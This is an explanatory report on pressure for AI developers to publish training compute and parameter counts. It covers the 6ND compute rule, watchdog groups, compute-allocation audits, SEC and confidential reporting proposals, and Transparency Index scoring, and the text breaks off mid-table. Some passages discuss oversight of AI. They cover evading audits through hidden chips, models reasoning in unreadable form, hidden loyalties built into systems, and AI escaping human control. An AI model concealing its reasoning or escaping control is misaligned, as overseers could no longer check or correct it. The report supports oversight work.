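# Outside pressure on AI developers to publish training compute and parameter counts

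## What training compute and parameter counts are, and when developers stopped publishing them

Parameter count and training compute both describe the scale of an AI model. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the model, and is the usual measure of its size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Until early 2023, the leading AI developers commonly published both. Most now publish neither for their most capable models, and several watchdogs (bodies outside the companies and government that monitor, rate or publicly press developers) want them to resume.

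Publishing a number makes it available to anyone. A company can also report the number to a regulator, who may keep it confidential, or let an outside auditor check it against internal records, and it can do either without telling the public anything. The distinction matters in practice because the figures exist. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already have to know their training compute for regulatory reporting and could release it within a day.

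### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a neural network, in effect a long calculation that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the calculation multiplies by. They start as random values, which training adjusts. Everything the model learns is stored in them.

Models read text in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, so a text has more tokens than words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

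Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model.

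Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of such operations a chip performs each second. Training totals run to more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros.

This definition leaves open what to include and how to count it. The figures in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a public chart of training compute, cover pretraining and any later fine-tuning of the same model. They count a combined multiply-and-add step as two operations and do not adjust for the precision of the numbers the chips work with. They exclude earlier experiments and failed runs, although a developer may have used a great deal of computing power on them before the final training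 run.

### Where the six in C ≈ 6ND comes from

For pretraining, anyone who knows the parameter count and the number of training tokens can work out the compute on paper. The rule is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads during training. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, set out the accounting behind it in 2020.

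To process one token, the network uses each parameter about once, multiplying by it and adding the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or about 2N for a model with N parameters. Engineers call this the forward pass, and a finished model does only this when it answers a question.

Training also requires a backward pass, which traces the prediction error back through the network. It calculates both how the error would change with each parameter and how it would change with each intermediate value that one layer passes to the next. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N operations per token to the forward pass's 2N. Multiplying the total of 6N by D tokens gives the rule.

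GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), makes an easy example. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's own table gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, because it uses the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. It also gives the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is the work a machine performing 10^15 operations per second would do in 3,640 days, or roughly ten years. A common legal threshold today, 10^26 FLOP, is a little under 320 times GPT-3's total.

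The rule is an approximation because it ignores attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same passage. OpenAI's researchers put attention at typically less than 10 percent of the total compute for the models in their table. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give for the forward pass, the omitted compute, as a fraction of 2N, equals the length of the passage divided by twelve times the width of the network. GPT-3 read passages of 2,048 tokens, and the rule is less reliable for models that train on much longer ones. It is also less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model has to write answers before it can learn from them, and writing them takes forward passes that a count of pretraining tokens does not include.

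Researchers still use this rule. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses it in exactly this form, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same 2N for the forward pass and twice that for the backward pass.

Neither number can therefore substitute for the other. The table below lists three models from a list in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from the online database *Compute-intensive models*.

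| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on about four times as many tokens, so the two took nearly the same compute to train. Llama 3 405B has a little more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3 and took about 120 times the compute. Someone who knew only the parameter counts would have ranked Chinchilla far below Gopher and greatly underestimated the jump from GPT-3 to Llama 3.

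### Why one model can have two parameter counts

In GPT-3, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many newer models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel subnetworks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, a downloadable model that researchers tested on biomedical questions in *Can Open-Source LLMs Compete with Commercial Models?* (2024), works this way. The design is efficient because the model can store a lot without using all of it at every step.

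Such a model has a total parameter count and a much smaller count of active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Alan D. Thompson, a commentator who maintains a large table of AI models, notes that the two can differ by a factor of ten. He treats the total as a measure of the model's full capacity and the active count as what drives the cost of running it.

The 6ND rule should also use the active count, because idle parameters perform no arithmetic. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on ten trillion tokens. Using the total count instead would give 6 × 10^25, which is ten times too high. OpenAI's 2020 table already had a column to correct for this problem in T5, an older Google model with separate halves for reading and writing text, in which only half of the parameters work on any given token. The table therefore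 lists three operations per parameter per token for the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, compared with six for GPT-3.

A company that announces only that its model has "a trillion parameters" reveals something about the model's capacity but very little about what it took to train.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI published the parameters, training tokens and compute for eight sizes of GPT-3, with the arithmetic laid out in columns so that readers could redo it. Other companies were similarly open for a while. In 2022 *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* listed parameters and training compute for Google's LaMDA and PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. PaLM was the largest of these, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

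The change came in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report covers exam results and safety testing at length, but OpenAI wrote that it contained "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" and several other matters, citing competition and safety. OpenAI clearly had the compute figure and considered it important. One section describes how its engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve relating loss to compute, based on smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The published graph sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see how much less compute the smaller models used relative to GPT-4, but not the absolute amount for any model.

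In the same passage, OpenAI committed to independent auditing. Instead of publishing further technical details, it planned to share them with chosen third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

By October 2023, many other developers were withholding these figures, as OpenAI was. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) assessed ten developers and found that most did not disclose even the size of their main model. None of the seven that kept their weights private earned more than 14 percent of the available points on compute. One of the seven was Google, which had been open about PaLM the year before but was assessed on its successor, PaLM 2. Neither the scores nor the timing shows whether Google and the others followed OpenAI's example or reached the same decision for their own reasons.

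When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the files and count the parameters, even if the developer never announces the number. For a mixture-of-experts model, the accompanying configuration normally lets them work out the active count as well. The files don't reveal training compute, because they hold only the finished values and no record of how many tokens the model was trained on, so outsiders depend on the developer to publish that information. Meta stated the compute for Llama 3 405B in a paper, and the figure matches the 6ND rule. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its next flagship.

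Smaller companies are also disclosing less. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure a year later. None of the leading models on the timeline Ritchie published in December 2026 has a compute figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even an outside estimate.

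### Who the watchdogs are

Seven groups do most of the asking, rating and estimating. Their purposes differ considerably, and only some treat compute as a main concern.

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI, and grades AI companies on safety. The cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in 2014. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start its research program in 2015, the programmer Vitalik Buterin later paid for a $25 million grant program, and its endowment stood at $665.8 million in 2021. It is the most openly political of the seven. In March 2023, the month of the GPT-4 report, it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems. SaferAI, a much smaller Paris nonprofit, rates how well companies manage the risks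 of their models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies on what they disclose, not on how safe they are. ("Foundation model" is the academic term for a large general-purpose model that others build products on.) Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton produced the first edition, and the 2025 team also includes researchers from UC Berkeley. One of the project's leaders, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the scores were final by then and that Rishi Bommasani, another project leader, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

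Epoch AI supplies most of the numbers in this debate. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) describes the organization, which Jaime Sevilla directs, as a research nonprofit devoted to "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI". Its database covers more than 3,700 models going back to the 1950s, and lists parameters, training data and compute where Epoch AI can find or estimate them. Donors fund the work. The largest recent gift listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding* is $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

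Our World in Data turns Epoch AI's database into public charts. The site publishes data on global problems, and the nonprofit Global Change Data Lab runs it with researchers at the University of Oxford. Its entry into this dispute is a little unusual because AI is only one of its many topics, which include poverty, health and energy. It entered on 7 December 2026, when Bachler, Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina argued in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) that companies should have to publish the training compute of their models.

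METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do on their own, such as how long a software task they can finish. It is mainly interested in these abilities and how dangerous they might be, and it treats compute as one input to that question.

Dean and Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their later paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), proposes that companies log all the computing power they use and publish how it divides among research, serving customers and other work. These figures would show compute allocation across a whole company over a period of time, but would not by themselves reveal how much compute went into any one model.

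## What outside groups ask developers to publish, and why

Outside groups disagree about how much developers should disclose, and to whom. Their requests range from one training-compute figure per model to public access to nearly all of a company's research. In between, campaigners want companies to show how they divide their computing power, include more operating figures in their financial filings, or report to the government in confidence. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI also put pressure on companies by publishing grades, because a company that wants a better grade has to meet their criteria.

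### One compute figure per model

In December 2026, Our World in Data made the smallest request, asking companies to publish how much computation went into training each model. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina proposed this as a simple way for the companies to act on their leaders' statements. In a CNBC interview that September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". In an essay the same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

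Their argument starts from two causes of progress in AI. Companies have trained larger models on more data, which takes more compute. Researchers have also found more efficient algorithms and ways to get more out of the same hardware, which the article groups as "know-how".

Compute runs into physical limits. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, and new data centers sometimes need more electricity than the local grid can supply. Chip plants, grid connections and power stations take years to build. Politics can cause further delays, since governments restrict who may buy advanced chips and residents oppose data centers near their homes. Know-how doesn't face the same bottlenecks, because developers can improve an algorithm without building a new power station.

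How much of AI's recent progress came from compute and how much from know-how therefore affects how fast it could advance. If most came from compute, the shortage of chips and power could eventually slow progress, and some of the more dramatic growth scenarios would look less likely. If most came from know-how, capabilities could keep jumping without a great increase in resources, and governments would have little time to react. The article compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when people could not tell how far growth would go without knowing whether it came from more workers putting in longer hours, which has an obvious ceiling, or from machines that let each worker produce far more.

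Outsiders cannot measure the split, because companies don't publish their compute figures and public estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Ritchie adds a tactical reason to ask for this number first. A company already has it, so it cannot make the excuses it could make for other requests, such as that public reporting of security incidents takes time to set up or that its risk testing is too complex to explain quickly.

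To separate the progress that comes from know-how from the progress that comes from more compute, an analyst needs both a model's training compute and some measure of what the model can do. Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in January, and in December released another that matched its test scores with 2 × 10^25. Know-how would then have cut the compute needed for that level of performance by a factor of five. More often, the later model scores higher and also uses more compute. The analyst then has to estimate how much the extra compute alone would have raised the scores, which is possible with a long series of models whose compute is known. Outsiders cannot attempt either comparison without the compute figures.

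The weakest step is the claim that the physical limits don't apply to know-how. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which need the same scarce chips as training. A chip shortage could therefore slow know-how too, though probably by less. The figure that Our World in Data wants would not show the size of this effect, because its chart leaves out experiments and failed runs.

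### Do inputs matter, and can one number mislead?

Ritchie argues that what goes into AI systems helps to show where their capabilities are heading and how quickly. Test scores describe today's models, but forecasting next year's also requires some idea of what has made models improve. She acknowledges the objection that people should care about what AI systems can do, not what went into them, and agrees that capabilities are what count for security, jobs and scientific progress.

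People who want strict regulation raise a related doubt. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal law from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls compute "an imperfect proxy for capability". Better algorithms let later models match earlier ones with less training, so a fixed compute threshold gradually stops catching the most capable systems. This is a problem for anyone who uses compute to decide which models are dangerous. If anything, it helps the argument from Our World in Data, because the three authors want to measure the widening gap between compute and capability. Their reply holds for forecasting, but someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to release would learn much more from the results of safety tests.

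The other objection is that a single number will be misleading. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's post, expected companies to count FLOP in different ways, so their figures would not be comparable. He added that a FLOP on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, is not equivalent to one on an NVL72, a rack of 72 much newer Nvidia chips.

Inconsistent counting is the easier part to answer. One company might count a combined multiply-and-add step as two operations and another as one, so their figures would differ by a factor of two. That difference is small next to a factor of 30, and a company could remove it by stating its method in a sentence.

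The point about chips is partly right. The same calculation gives the same total on a slow chip as on a fast one. But newer chips get some of their speed from using shorter, less precise numbers, and a plain count gives a low-precision multiplication the same weight as a high-precision one. A company could address this too, by publishing the precision alongside the total.

A more serious difficulty is what the compute figure covers. A company can train a very large model, keep it in-house, then train a smaller model on its answers and release that one. The smaller model's own training might take little compute. Anyone comparing it with earlier models would credit know-how for progress that came from the large model's compute. Careful definitions only partly help, because so much of the relevant compute is used outside the released model's training.

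### How a company divides its compute

The AI Futures Project wants an account of everything a company's chips do. Lifland (2026) gave the group's reasons in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* on 10 November, and Dean and Larsen published a detailed procedure a week later.

Unlike Our World in Data, the group aims to get companies to begin "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. The goal is close to that of the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, though pacing can take milder forms than a halt. Lifland argues that companies could evade almost every such plan by using hidden chips. A company could promise to cap its research, to wait before using a new model internally, or to seek approval before each large training run, and then break that promise on chips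 that nobody monitors. It could also switch off required safeguards on those chips. Enforcing any of these promises therefore requires an account of all the compute.

Lifland also thinks watching only the big training runs would be a mistake. If a rule delays those runs while researchers keep improving their methods, unused improvements pile up. Progress could come in a sudden burst once someone approves the next run, and in the meantime China could steal the methods.

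Under Dean and Larsen's procedure, a company first logs every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets, and pointers to any further jobs or AI agents the job started, so that a reader can follow a chain of automated work. Entries for jobs that serve customers include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output later feeds into training. They also include the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that forbids storing it.

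A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one. The company therefore then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

Next, the company sorts the jobs by purpose, using a mixture of AI and human reviewers. The main distinction is between work that makes models more capable and other work. "Capabilities" compute includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases. They do not think the exact boundary matters much, as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from work it classifies as non-capabilities. The company also estimates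 how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

The two illustrations below come from their proposal. Neither describes a real company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output reused in training | 2% | 1% |
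| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The reused output counts toward capabilities, which brings that total to 66 percent without pacing and 20 percent with it. (The 1 percent in the last column is what the other shares leave over.)

The company would publish these shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The sample would let outsiders judge whether the work classed as safety research really is safety research.

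Dean and Larsen want developers to publish all this through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and move as soon as possible to financial filings or dedicated regulation. A chief executive and board who face penalties for a false figure have good reason to check it themselves before publication, though executives could still lie and staff could still mislead them.

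Finally, Lifland explains that the outside auditor has to establish that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that there is no other compute the auditor can't see. Dean and Larsen judge the basic version of their procedure too weak to verify a slowdown if a company tries hard to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even then.

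That figure is an estimate about a design, and Dean and Larsen write that they are not very confident in any given detail of the design. How reassuring the figure is depends on the limit the auditor must enforce. They discuss a cap of 15 percent on capabilities work from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by about a year. If the error means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15 percent could be using 21. That would still be far below the 66 percent in the first illustration, so an auditor could confirm a large cut even if they could not enforce the exact cap.

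Lifland treats third-party verification as required and public disclosure as desirable, so a company could meet the minimum without telling the public anything. Dean and Larsen see more value in openness, because competitors and the public could then believe a company that says it is slowing down, and other companies might follow.

Even a published disclosure would not answer the question from Our World in Data, because the examples give shares but not totals. A company could report 64 percent for capabilities two years in a row even if it had tripled its stock of chips in between.

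### Figures for investors

The AI Disclosures Project, which Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly direct, approaches the subject through financial regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides what companies must tell investors, and public companies already have to give it a lot of information. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argued that people spend too much time on how often AI companies should report, and that it would be more useful to settle which AI risks already matter enough to investors that a company should disclose them immediately.

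On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the registration document that a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, found two gaps in the document and urged the SEC to ask for more information.

Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 percent of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. Anthropic does not state how much it pays each company or earns through each, and it had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. Strauss and O'Reilly think existing SEC rules can largely fill these gaps in disclosure, because the rules require a company to disclose contracts on which its business substantially depends.

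The other gap concerns tokens, the unit in which Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales. The filing does not give the number of tokens its models processed for customers, or the revenue and cost per token. It also does not state how much of Anthropic's contracted computing capacity has arrived or is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with oil and gas producers, who must report their output, average price and average cost per barrel under common definitions. They want the same for AI, including a common definition of a token.

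Investors need to know how much of Anthropic's computing capacity is in use to judge whether it will pay for itself. The company typically orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its near-term costs are fixed regardless of demand. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute costs rose by 77 percent while its revenue rose by 47 percent. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of $5 billion in expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

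Neither gap concerns the training compute or parameter count of any model. Cost per token might hint faintly at a model's size, since each token takes more arithmetic when the model has more active parameters. But it also depends on chip prices, electricity and how busy the machines are, so nobody could work out a parameter count from it. The approach still interests people who want those numbers because it shows how a figure could become public with legal penalties behind it.

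### Confidential reports to the government

Americans for Responsible Innovation published its blueprint on 10 August 2026. The blueprint would require the largest developers to report regularly, but mainly to the government.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes reporting rules for developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would file a confidential quarterly report on how much of its own research AI has taken over. If something important changed between reports, it would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change. The proposal follows the SEC's system of quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events.

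To measure automation, the company would report the share of compute used by AI systems working autonomously in each of four categories of research activity. It could add its own estimates, such as how many hours of a human researcher's time the AI work replaced, but only as a supplement, because an auditor can check a share of compute far more easily. The company would also report what fraction of the AI systems' output a person had examined, and whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge it properly.

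The blueprint gives three reasons for focusing on automated research. First, it could speed up every other danger and advance faster than regulators update their standards. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so reporting is easier to set up now than it will be later. Third, experts still disagree about whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway acceleration or stalls, and the evidence that could settle this is held by companies that have strong incentives to keep it private.

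That last reason is close to Our World in Data's concern. Both groups want to know how quickly AI might advance and believe that company records would provide much of the answer, but they differ over who should see those records. Under the blueprint, the public would get summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, topics that Americans for Responsible Innovation considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to ordinary readers. The public would also get a periodic government report that combines the companies' data. An exemption from freedom-of-information law would protect trade secrets. The measures the blueprint lists for the filings do not include a model's parameter count or total training compute.

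In exchange for the secrecy, the government could examine a company's internal records itself or send in an accredited outside examiner, and it could penalize knowingly false statements. A company that corrected an honest mistake would not be penalized.

The group has continued to press Washington since then. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give officials a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own technology to build their next models. The group is also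 open to public disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* names it among the supporters of a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, would set disclosure requirements for the largest models.

Others want companies to publish information about automated research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that frontier companies publicly share what they know about its trends and risks, and that Congress pass a law requiring them to be transparent about how they manage those risks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar case. Much of the best information is inside the companies, and automated research could speed up progress with little warning. The government and the public could therefore both be unprepared, and a confidential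 filing would help only the government.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project also makes the largest demand. Its *Plan A*, from July 2026, imagines an arms-control agreement under which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes "total research transparency" as the core of the plan. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, such as training code, designs or the curves that relate compute to performance, and could run any experiment that any researcher can run. Model weights would stay inaccessible, even to the researchers, and customers' data would stay private. Training compute and parameter counts would be a small part of what became public.

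Cotra works at METR, and supports the idea partly because of METR's experience asking companies for information. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, published in May 2026, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but not for a detailed description of its training process. All four companies answered that they did not use such designs. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, the companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the full material.

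A request for training compute would fit badly into that arrangement, because a company that shares only what bears directly on misalignment could reasonably leave the figure out. The best reason for wanting it is to track the general pace of progress, and it is only loosely related to how any one model behaves.

If everything were open, outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts will matter. Anyone could very easily check whether a company kept to a standard, including researchers at rival companies, who know best what to look for. Cotra adds that a company would find it much harder to build a hidden loyalty to itself into systems that governments and armies may come to rely on.

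Cotra acknowledges that the plan would in effect wipe out the intellectual property of some of the world's most powerful companies and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects that a narrower system of outside audits is the most anyone will get, and building one is METR's job.

But when Cotra (2026) returned to auditing that September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she warned that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Compute is easier to audit because a company can state a total and an auditor can compare it with the logs.

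## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores compute and model size

The Foundation Model Transparency Index records which facts AI companies publish about their models, including training compute and model size. Editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions worth one point each, so a company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, two of the 100 indicators concern total amounts of compute, and the parameter count is one part of another indicator.

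### From questionnaire to published score

In 2023 the researchers gathered all the information themselves from public sources. Since 2024 they have asked companies to write reports, which can include previously unpublished facts.

For the 2025 edition they contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses. Each had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to answer all 100 questions about its flagship model. The researchers wrote the reports for six others that they thought too significant to leave out, namely Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among the companies that declined, and they received no score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the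 13 reports. (CRFM is the Center for Research on Foundation Models, the Stanford group that houses the index.)

For the six companies that sent nothing, the researchers searched websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. They also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, over the same material and checked everything it found. The agent was good at finding scattered facts about products and policies, but much less useful for the indicators on how a company built its model, which include compute. On those indicators, it added at most one per company to what the researchers had found, and it missed as many as eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because such facts are usually in a few long technical documents that need close reading.

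Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. All 13 companies received their draft scores and had a week to make a first response, and many argued their case further in emails and meetings. On average, a company clarified or corrected about 19 answers and gained almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These changes are large compared with the average final score of about 41, and Wan and colleagues accept that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. The published reports give the researchers' reason for awarding or withholding each point.

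### The nine compute indicators

Nine indicators in the 2025 edition are about compute. The last column below combines the compute scores with what Wan and colleagues report about individual companies.

| Indicator | What a company must state | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Compute usage for final training run | Total compute and how the company measured it | IBM, Writer |
| Compute usage including R&D | The same, with experiments included | IBM, Writer |
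| Development duration for final training run | Calendar time and hardware-hours | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Compute hardware for final training run | Type and number of chips | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Compute provider | Who owns the chips | All except Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Energy usage for final training run | Energy used and how the company measured it | IBM, Writer |
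| Carbon emissions for final training run | Emissions and how the company measured them | IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Water usage for final training run | Clean water used and how the company measured it | IBM, Writer |
| Internal compute allocation | Compute given to each team | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |

For the final training run, a company need only give its compute, even an estimate, to one significant figure in a suitable unit, usually FLOP, and describe how it arrived at the number. The figure must cover every stage of training, so a company can't report pretraining and leave out reinforcement learning.

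Rounding training compute to one significant figure removes little useful detail. In the worst case, the true total is about 50 percent higher than the published one, as when a company that used 1.49 × 10^26 FLOP publishes 1 × 10^26. Differences between models can be far larger. For example, Llama 3 405B used 120 times as much compute as GPT-3.

The indicator that includes research and development exists because the final run can be a small or a large part of the total. IBM and Writer are the only companies to publish what their models cost. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $2 million spent on the final pretraining run and the rest on data processing, the search for good training settings, and later training and its experiments. Writer reported spending $7 million to $8 million, about $6 million of it on compute and $1.5 million on research and development.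 Wan and colleagues infer from these figures that the final run accounted for about 20 percent of IBM's cost and 80 percent of Writer's.

The sample answers for both FLOP indicators cite counting guidance in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The guidance leaves out versions of a model that the developer later discarded. This suits the indicator for the final run but is an odd fit for the one that is supposed to include experiments, since discarded versions are much of what experiments produce.

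Unlike the two FLOP indicators, the energy, carbon and water indicators allow for missing data. A company that can't measure one of these quantities, perhaps because it rents its chips, can still earn the point by explaining what information it lacks and why.

### Whether a company has to give a parameter count

The index scores the parameter count as part of the indicator "basic model properties", which covers five facts: the kinds of input a model takes, the kinds of output it produces, its components, its size and its architecture. Size generally means the number of parameters, to one significant figure. A company must disclose all five facts to earn the point, so the parameter count alone is not enough.

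Another indicator, "deeper model properties", requires a description of the architecture detailed enough for an outsider to build the model. A public configuration file meets this requirement. The wording doesn't mention a parameter count, though someone with such a file can normally work one out.

Neither indicator separates total from active parameters. DeepSeek met the size requirement for R1 with its total of 671 billion parameters. Another developer of a mixture-of-experts model could meet it the same way without releasing a configuration file, and outsiders would not know the active count they need to estimate compute with the 6ND rule.

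Anthropic objected to combining these facts in one indicator. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company argued that it publishes most of them apart from parameters and architecture, and asked the researchers either to award the point or to split the indicator. They did neither, and recorded that Anthropic had disclosed the inputs and outputs but not the components, size or architecture.

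Anthropic was right about the indicator's design, although splitting the indicator would not have earned the company anything for size. Under the present rule, a company that published its parameter count but not its architecture would score zero, the same as a company that published neither. The combined requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because the researchers accept an incomplete description of the architecture, and their sample answer is one sentence long. A company willing to reveal its model's size could probably supply such a description.

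Judging by the scores, six companies earned the basic point. Five of them, AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, had released their models' weights, so anyone could have counted the parameters anyway. The sixth, Writer, was the only company that disclosed its model's size while keeping its weights private.

### The 2025 results

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM came first in 2025 with 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies averaged 26 percent on the compute indicators. IBM and Writer each earned all nine points, and no other company earned more than four.

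The table gives the results for six prominent developers. Its model-information column covers four indicators: the two on model properties, one on which other models the developer built this one from, and one on how much time and compute the model needs to do a specified task.

| Company | Model | Total score | Compute | Model information | Basic and deeper properties |
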